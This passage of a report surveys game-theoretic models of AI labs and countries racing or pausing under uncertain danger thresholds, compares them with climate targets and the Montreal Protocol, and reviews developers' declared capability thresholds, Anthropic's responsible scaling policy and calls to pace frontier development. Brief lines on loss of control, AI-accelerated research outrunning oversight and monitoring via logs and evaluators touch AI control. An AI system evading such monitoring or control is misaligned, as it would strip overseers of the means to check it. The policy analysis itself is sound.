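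Some models of AI development do add up the risks that each lab creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each add to the danger through their own research. If one lab slows down, the total risk falls, but its rivals slow down only part of the way in response, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds all three. In the model, such a rule lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model explains why labs might race that fast but does not predict that they will. Adding labs makes each one race harder, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. If every lab published its findings immediately, however, they would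 all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, each would bear all the risk its research added, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

### How much uncertainty rivals can tolerate

A simple example, not taken from any of these models, shows when restraint fails. Several developers have stopped at the lowest level of capability that might be dangerous. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *W* above that level. Each further unit of capability is worth *g* to the developer that builds it, and every developer loses *L* if any of them crosses the threshold.

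If one developer goes *x* units further while the others stay where they are, it gains *gx* and raises the chance of catastrophe by *x*/*W*. On average, it comes out ahead by

*gx* − (*x*/*W*) × *L* = *x* × (*g* − *L*/*W*)

Stopping is therefore an equilibrium only if

*L* ≥ *gW*

Suppose *L* is 100 and *g* is 2, so restraint is possible only if the range is at most 50 units wide. If the range is 20 units wide, the next unit brings an average loss of 5, which is more than *g*, so the developer stops. If it is 80 units wide, the average loss is 1.25, which is less than *g*, and the developer continues.

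If the developers knew the threshold, going even one unit past it would bring the full loss of 100. A developer would cross it only if they could get more than 50 units past it, where the gains would outweigh the loss. Suppose no developer can get more than 30 units ahead. Then no developer would cross a known threshold, since they would gain 60 and lose 100 by going 30 units past it. With a range of 80 units, the same advance still brings in 60, but the expected loss is only 37.5.

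The condition has the same form as the dividing line in the climate experiments, but a climate player who took back a chip gained while leaving the group worse off, whereas AI developers who advance together all gain and the risk rises only once. If *L* is less than *gW* and no developer's gain is another's loss, they all expect to do better by continuing, even after counting the catastrophe. Only people outside the calculation who share the danger but not the gains would want them to stop.

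The developers face a prisoners' dilemma when part of each one's gain comes from its rivals. Suppose a developer gains 2 for each unit it advances, of which 1.5 is business taken from the others. If they all advance one unit in the 80-unit range, each gains only 0.5 and loses 1.25 on average. They would all prefer that everyone stop, but each would still go further if the others stopped.

A large enough loss does not guarantee restraint either. If all the developers have moved some way into the range, one that steps back gives up 2 per unit and leaves the risk unchanged, because the others are still there. A higher, more dangerous level can therefore also be an equilibrium.

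### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep AI development at a safe pace without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and development itself costs nothing.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and it rises at a constant speed *s* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster that would permanently end their profits can occur. The hazard may jump when the leading firm crosses the threshold, and it may keep rising as the firm moves further above it. If the firm pauses above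 the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profits rise by a proportion *α* with each unit of its own capability and fall by a smaller proportion *β* with each unit of its rival's. When the two firms advance together, each firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* per unit.

The firms can race forever, or they can *pace*, which means rising together with the threshold at speed *s* and running no risk. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, this extra growth is worth the danger whenever

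*λ* < (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*)

Pacing cannot last in that case. A firm that races from the threshold can never fall behind, so it gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

A higher cutoff determines whether racing can last. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it can hold back at the threshold for a while to avoid the hazard *λ*, but it then gives up growth of (1 − *s*)*α* in its own profits. It keeps racing if *λ* is smaller than (1 − *s*)*α*.

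For hazards that vary with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm. The table shows the three regions, with an example in which a year of racing adds 12% to a firm's profits, a year of racing by its rival reduces them by 8%, and safety advances at half its full speed.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
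|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 2% a year | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 6% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *s*)*α* | Above 6% a year | No | Yes |

In the middle region, the firms face a coordination game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that holds back until a racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

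In this model, cooperation is easier when the danger is greater, the firms are more patient, or safety progresses faster. But faster safety progress does not always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *s* gets to one. If safety starts far enough behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it that the leader races forever, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

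The three regions apply to firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. If firms can also respond to what happened earlier, each can threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower cutoff doesn't change. In part of the middle region, such firms can also cooperate by taking turns developing above the threshold. Both can earn more this way than by pacing, but they put the world at greater risk.

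### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that develop each system internally for a fixed time before deploying it. Only deployed systems earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

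Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. In between, if the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only up to a certain lag. For the firms in the table, with a discount rate of 5% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about ten months at a constant hazard of 2.1% and about four years at 2.5%. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

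Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator who works inside the company. The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it treats a system as harmless until its developer deploys it.

### What an unknown threshold would change

The firms in this model know exactly where the threshold is, and chance determines only when disaster occurs after they cross it. None of the extensions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* relaxes the assumption that firms know the threshold, but an earlier model does so in a different setting.

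*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Only further development creates risk, so it is as if disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold. Any level the firms have passed without a disaster is safe from then on, just as a total that has not yet ruined the reservoir is safe in Diekert's model. If the hazard is constant, the threshold is exponentially distributed, and the next unit of development is equally dangerous however far the firms have already gone.

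A firm whose rival has stopped also stops once the hazard at least equals the proportional gain in profits from going further. If *L* is the value of the firm's future profits, the proportional gain is *g*/*L* and the hazard at the bottom of a uniform range is 1/*W*, so this condition is equivalent to the rule *L* ≥ *gW*.

The firms can therefore stop racing even when they don't know the threshold. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level at which two equally advanced firms meet this condition, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. But competition can still push them past the level at which a firm with no serious rival would stop.

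This can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one example, the hazard is twice the proportional gain from advancing, so both firms would like to stop immediately. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. That is a very long delay, since a disaster would occur after one unit on average.

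Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping is possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly.

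Neither paper combines an unknown threshold with one that rises over time, but the example in the table suggests what would happen. Suppose the hazard is 7% a year everywhere above the threshold. If the firms know the threshold, racing is not an equilibrium. Now suppose they know only that it lies in a range as wide as five years of racing, and that the whole range rises as safety improves. They can still pace without risk along the bottom of the range. But a firm that enters the range is unlikely to be above the threshold at first, so the average hazard climbs gradually to 7% instead of jumping there. If the firms treat this average as the hazard, the effective hazard falls to about 5%, and racing becomes an equilibrium alongside pacing. Staying at the bottom of the range also costs each firm about 10% of the profits it would earn at the average threshold.

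This calculation leaves out what the firms would learn along the way, though they may learn little. With a 7% risk of disaster each year, a firm above the threshold has about an even chance of going ten years without one. A long period without a disaster is therefore much weaker evidence of safety here than in *Racing to Ruin*, where crossing the threshold brings disaster at once.

Developers may also not know how fast safety is improving. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, without knowing how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, the most advanced system starts out about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. Even if all computing power goes to safety research, fixing this takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, and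 the deadline allows 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. The model represents the rival only through the deadline, so the result shows whether a policy is feasible, not whether developers would choose it.

### Why other models reach different conclusions

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could be in states' own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The paper's model has no danger threshold. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

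The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Both race if they think it would be comparatively mild, and both pause if they think it would be bad enough. In between, the states may face a coordination game, or the one that is ahead may pause while the one behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be sure of winning a race. This works quite differently from uncertainty about where the danger begins.

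A state in this model can only pause or race, so it also cannot go slightly further for a slightly higher risk, which is the temptation that makes restraint fail when *L* is less than *gW*. It must accept the whole 15% risk or none of it, which makes racing more like crossing a known threshold.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without solving a formal model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They describe the usual case for racing as a prisoners' dilemma in which a country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back. They reject this ranking because racing could lead to war or a loss of control even for the winner, and because winning might not bring lasting dominance. They also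 argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, although they accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race anyway.

That exception is close to the starting point of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's model has no capability threshold either. Two players are already racing to deploy AGI, and the probability *π* that it will be safe rises with the time spent on safety research. The prize is worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

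leader: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Suppose *π* is 80%, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Between these values, a player deploys despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower value stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 251.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

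This conclusion depends on Tan's assumption that when one player holds back, the other deploys at that same moment with the same chance of disaster, so restraint never reduces the risk. If holding back had some chance of persuading the rival to wait as well, both could do more safety research, the risk would fall, and *D* would again affect the decision. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

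A player who believes its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates its chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, a loss of 100 from a catastrophe adds 10 to the value of going first. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. If the follower received half the prize, going first would bring no advantage.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger can prolong a race, but for a different reason. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger persists after the firms stop, so stopping only prevents it from growing. A uniformly higher hazard then makes the firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

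Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could sustain a pause if each would gain by secretly breaking it. In the model, the hazard rises smoothly with capability, with no threshold, and falls as safety research accumulates. The result depends on how quickly one country can catch up with the other.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind. It would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader discovers in time that the follower is secretly advancing, it can restart its own programme. But computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started two years in.

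In Gan's model, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If a country that cheats has a probability *q* of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so complying is at least as good when *q* is 32% or more. As the time available shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, which is what it gains from avoiding a race. With the costs that Gan assumes, cooperation is possible until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries instead commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation is possible until month 25.5. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

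The countries would not need to know where the danger begins to make such an agreement, because it freezes both at levels they have already reached. Inspections and the threat of a renewed race enforce it. Barrett similarly recommended that climate treaties find a means of enforcement that does not depend on a threshold. But if the leader has already passed a dangerous level when the pause begins, the danger remains until safety research reduces it.

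## Evidence outside the laboratory: climate targets and the thresholds AI developers declare

When nobody knows where a dangerous threshold lies, governments and companies sometimes announce a limit of their own. Danger may begin well below or well above such a *declared threshold*. The best-known examples are the two climate targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which countries agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

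### Climate targets and the ice sheets

Scientists know of no tipping point at exactly 2°C. Their estimates are ranges, such as the 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide that Barrett cites for the loss of the large ice sheets. The targets can be roughly converted to the same scale by assuming that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million eventually warms the world by 3°C, a common central estimate, and ignoring all other gases. The last column of the table assumes that the ice-sheet threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in Barrett's range.

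| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Eventual warming | Chance of having passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.0°C | 0% |
| 396 | 1.5°C | 23% |
| 430 (roughly the level in 2026) | 1.9°C | 40% |
| 444 | 2.0°C | 47% |
| 550 | 2.9°C | 100% |

On these assumptions, a world that met the 2°C target exactly would still have almost an even chance of losing the ice sheets. Missing the target slightly would barely change the risk, because each extra part per million adds half a percentage point on either side of 2°C. The concentration rises by roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, so a country responsible for 2% of the rise adds about 0.025 percentage points to the risk each year. This gives the country little incentive of its own to cut emissions, and the treaty in Barrett's model failed because of the same weak incentive.

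The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s. In Diekert's reservoir, decades inside the range of possible thresholds without a disaster would show that the current level was safe. For the climate, they show very little because ice sheets take centuries to respond.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projects warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully carry out their pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement in January 2026 to cancel about 0.1°C of the recent improvement in projected warming. Emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024 to the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Down To Earth's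 *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. By November 2025, only 60 parties, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted new pledges for 2035.

Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also gave less than they pledged when the threshold was very uncertain. But their pledges at least added up to the average threshold, whereas national pledges do not add up to the climate target.

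The targets may still have had an effect. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming. The projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, although UNEP attributes some of the progress to changes in method. Cheaper solar panels and batteries might have lowered emissions without any target. Barrett and Dannenberg could compare contributions in the same game with and without a threshold, but we can't observe what emissions would have been if governments had never declared a target.

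### A treaty with its own deterrent

The closest comparison is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members ban trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every UN member state has since joined.

The trade ban works even if nobody knows how much ozone loss is dangerous, because a government's decision depends on how many of its trading partners have joined, which it can count. Suppose that staying out saves a country 30, and that the ban would cost it 50 if all its trade were with members, and proportionally less if only some of it were. The country gains by joining once members account for more than 60% of its trade. The treaty thus creates a coordination game, in which each country joins if enough of its partners do, and everyone can see the threshold. The treaty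 also took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone.

Trade restrictions are only one of the differences between the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded, and the Paris Agreement, which is falling short. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and found substitutes fairly quickly. Richer countries also paid for much of the change in poorer ones. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, so a comparable trade ban would be far more expensive to impose. Governments rarely have to carry out a threat that works, so there are few cases for measuring how much the threat achieved.

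### How AI developers define their thresholds

AI developers have no measure of risk equivalent to temperature, so most describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no single authoritative set of thresholds. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined 12 company policies and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, as cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

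AI developers use different kinds of thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would result. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic described a possible cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026. Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had specified no threshold.

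The three largest developers all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could outrun efforts to understand and control new models.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the rate it would expect, and twice the fastest it has sustained, without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
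| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum for all three: progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They arrived at it by comparing how far each definition puts a company ahead of the trend. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, so both put the company 12 months ahead. They chose the faster version as the minimum because only more advanced AI could meet it.

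They would measure the rate by taking the gain between a company's two latest leading models, on an index that combines many tests, and dividing it by the time between the releases. They would compare this rate with a trend from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024, because a trend that kept updating would rise along with progress and might never reveal a break.

Under the less demanding definition, a company that advanced at three times the trend would be two years ahead of it after 12 months but would never cross the common minimum, however long it continued at that rate. A company could also lower its measured rate by postponing a release, which would spread the same gain over a longer period.

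Anterola and colleagues had mixed success with other dangers. For cyberattacks, evaluators can check whether a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. For biological weapons, the companies' wording already overlaps at the lower level, but Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare to provide data, and the closest thing to a test of the whole process is a set of trials that only Anthropic runs and outsiders cannot replicate.

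### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubling of progress in the table, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a measure of computing power and efficiency by nine each year. Doubling the rate fits two normal years of growth into one, so the measure grows about 81-fold.

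*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its share offering. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it stated that it now considered the threshold met. It said it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the safety document assesses a particular model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

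Outside experts thought Anthropic might have met the threshold earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required two, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it by early November, judging by METR's later findings for October. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

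A country that wants to know whether the world has passed 2°C faces a similar but smaller problem, since it must choose a baseline and average temperatures over several years. But thermometers measure temperature directly, while Anthropic had to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. Declaring a threshold replaced uncertainty about where danger begins with uncertainty about whether the company had reached the threshold. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays constant.

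A company that judges by expectation gets an earlier warning than one that waits for test results, which improve only after the research behind them is complete. In the Australian experiment, even an accurate warning could come too late for a group to be sure of safety. But outsiders can check past results more easily than forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing omits which models Anthropic had in mind and how much acceleration it expected.

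Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It must delay development in only two situations. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its precautions match theirs.

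These are the promises of a conditional cooperator, who contributes if others do. They don't cover the case in which a careless competitor is close behind, where Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. They also depend on knowing what competitors are doing. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and neither duty to delay takes effect when the evidence is unclear.

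### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's work and warned that AI might eventually develop its own successors. 龙's Chinese news report on the essay, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, quotes its view that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not themselves promise to slow down, and they pointed to the competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

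Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democracies seek similar agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The second step requires other companies to take part and, for some forms of coordination, government support. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

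*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX said they agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. None of the statements Berkowitz quotes gave a speed or a date. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei himself said companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down longer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company would accept evaluators but would not pace development on its own.

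The statements make it easier for each company to believe that the others would welcome a limit. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed one in July because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". But a company that kept developing AI at full speed would break almost none of the statements' promises.

### Whether a declared threshold can replace an unknown one

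A declared threshold gives everyone the same number to aim for, but a developer can still gain by exceeding it if the true threshold is uncertain. In the earlier example of AI developers, when the range of possible thresholds is 80 units wide, a developer that goes 30 units past the point where the others have stopped gains 60 and expects to lose 37.5, for an expected net gain of 22.5.

Now suppose all the developers declare their current level to be the limit. That changes neither figure, so the developer still crosses. To deter it, somebody has to impose an expected penalty of at least 22.5. If evaluators catch only half the violations, the penalty for each one caught must be at least 45. The danger already provides part of the deterrent, so without it the expected penalty would have to be 60.

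If the range is only 40 units wide, going 30 units further brings an expected loss of 75, and no developer wants to do it while the others hold back. The declaration could then work without a penalty, because each developer could expect the others to stop at the same point. A shared number therefore helps most when the range is narrow enough that restraint is already an equilibrium, and nobody knows how wide the range is for AI. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, all players could announce a group target, but most broke their pledges when the range was widest.

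A company that ignores its own limit may be penalised by losing the trust of employees, customers and governments, but it can also change the limit. Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It then dropped the pledge, partly because competitors might not stop. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many close observers considered this a broken commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but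 raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. Nobody can tell whether the company would have kept its old pledge, so the episode is weak evidence about the value of a firm commitment. It does show that a company can avoid the reputational damage of breaking a pledge by revising it beforehand, although the revision also does the company some harm.

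Law can make it harder for developers to redraw their thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows the state to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the value of a leading model, and holding companies to their own wording gives them a reason to word their frameworks loosely. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that independent bodies should help set and oversee the thresholds, as they do for food and medicines. It objects that when a Google model passed an early warning threshold in 2025, Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged the result and decided on the response.

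A penalty only works if somebody notices the violation. Outside evaluators can help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Checking is harder between countries. In the passages that 龙 quotes, Anthropic warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues during a pause may take the lead.

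A shared definition would let evaluators compare companies even before anyone enforces it, and Anterola and colleagues point out that a future oversight body could enforce it. It would also make conditional promises more practical, because Anthropic can match its competitors' precautions above a threshold only if it can tell which of their models have crossed it. The danger is that companies start worrying only when they reach the common minimum. Anterola and colleagues allow stricter limits, but a company that adopts one still bears the cost alone.
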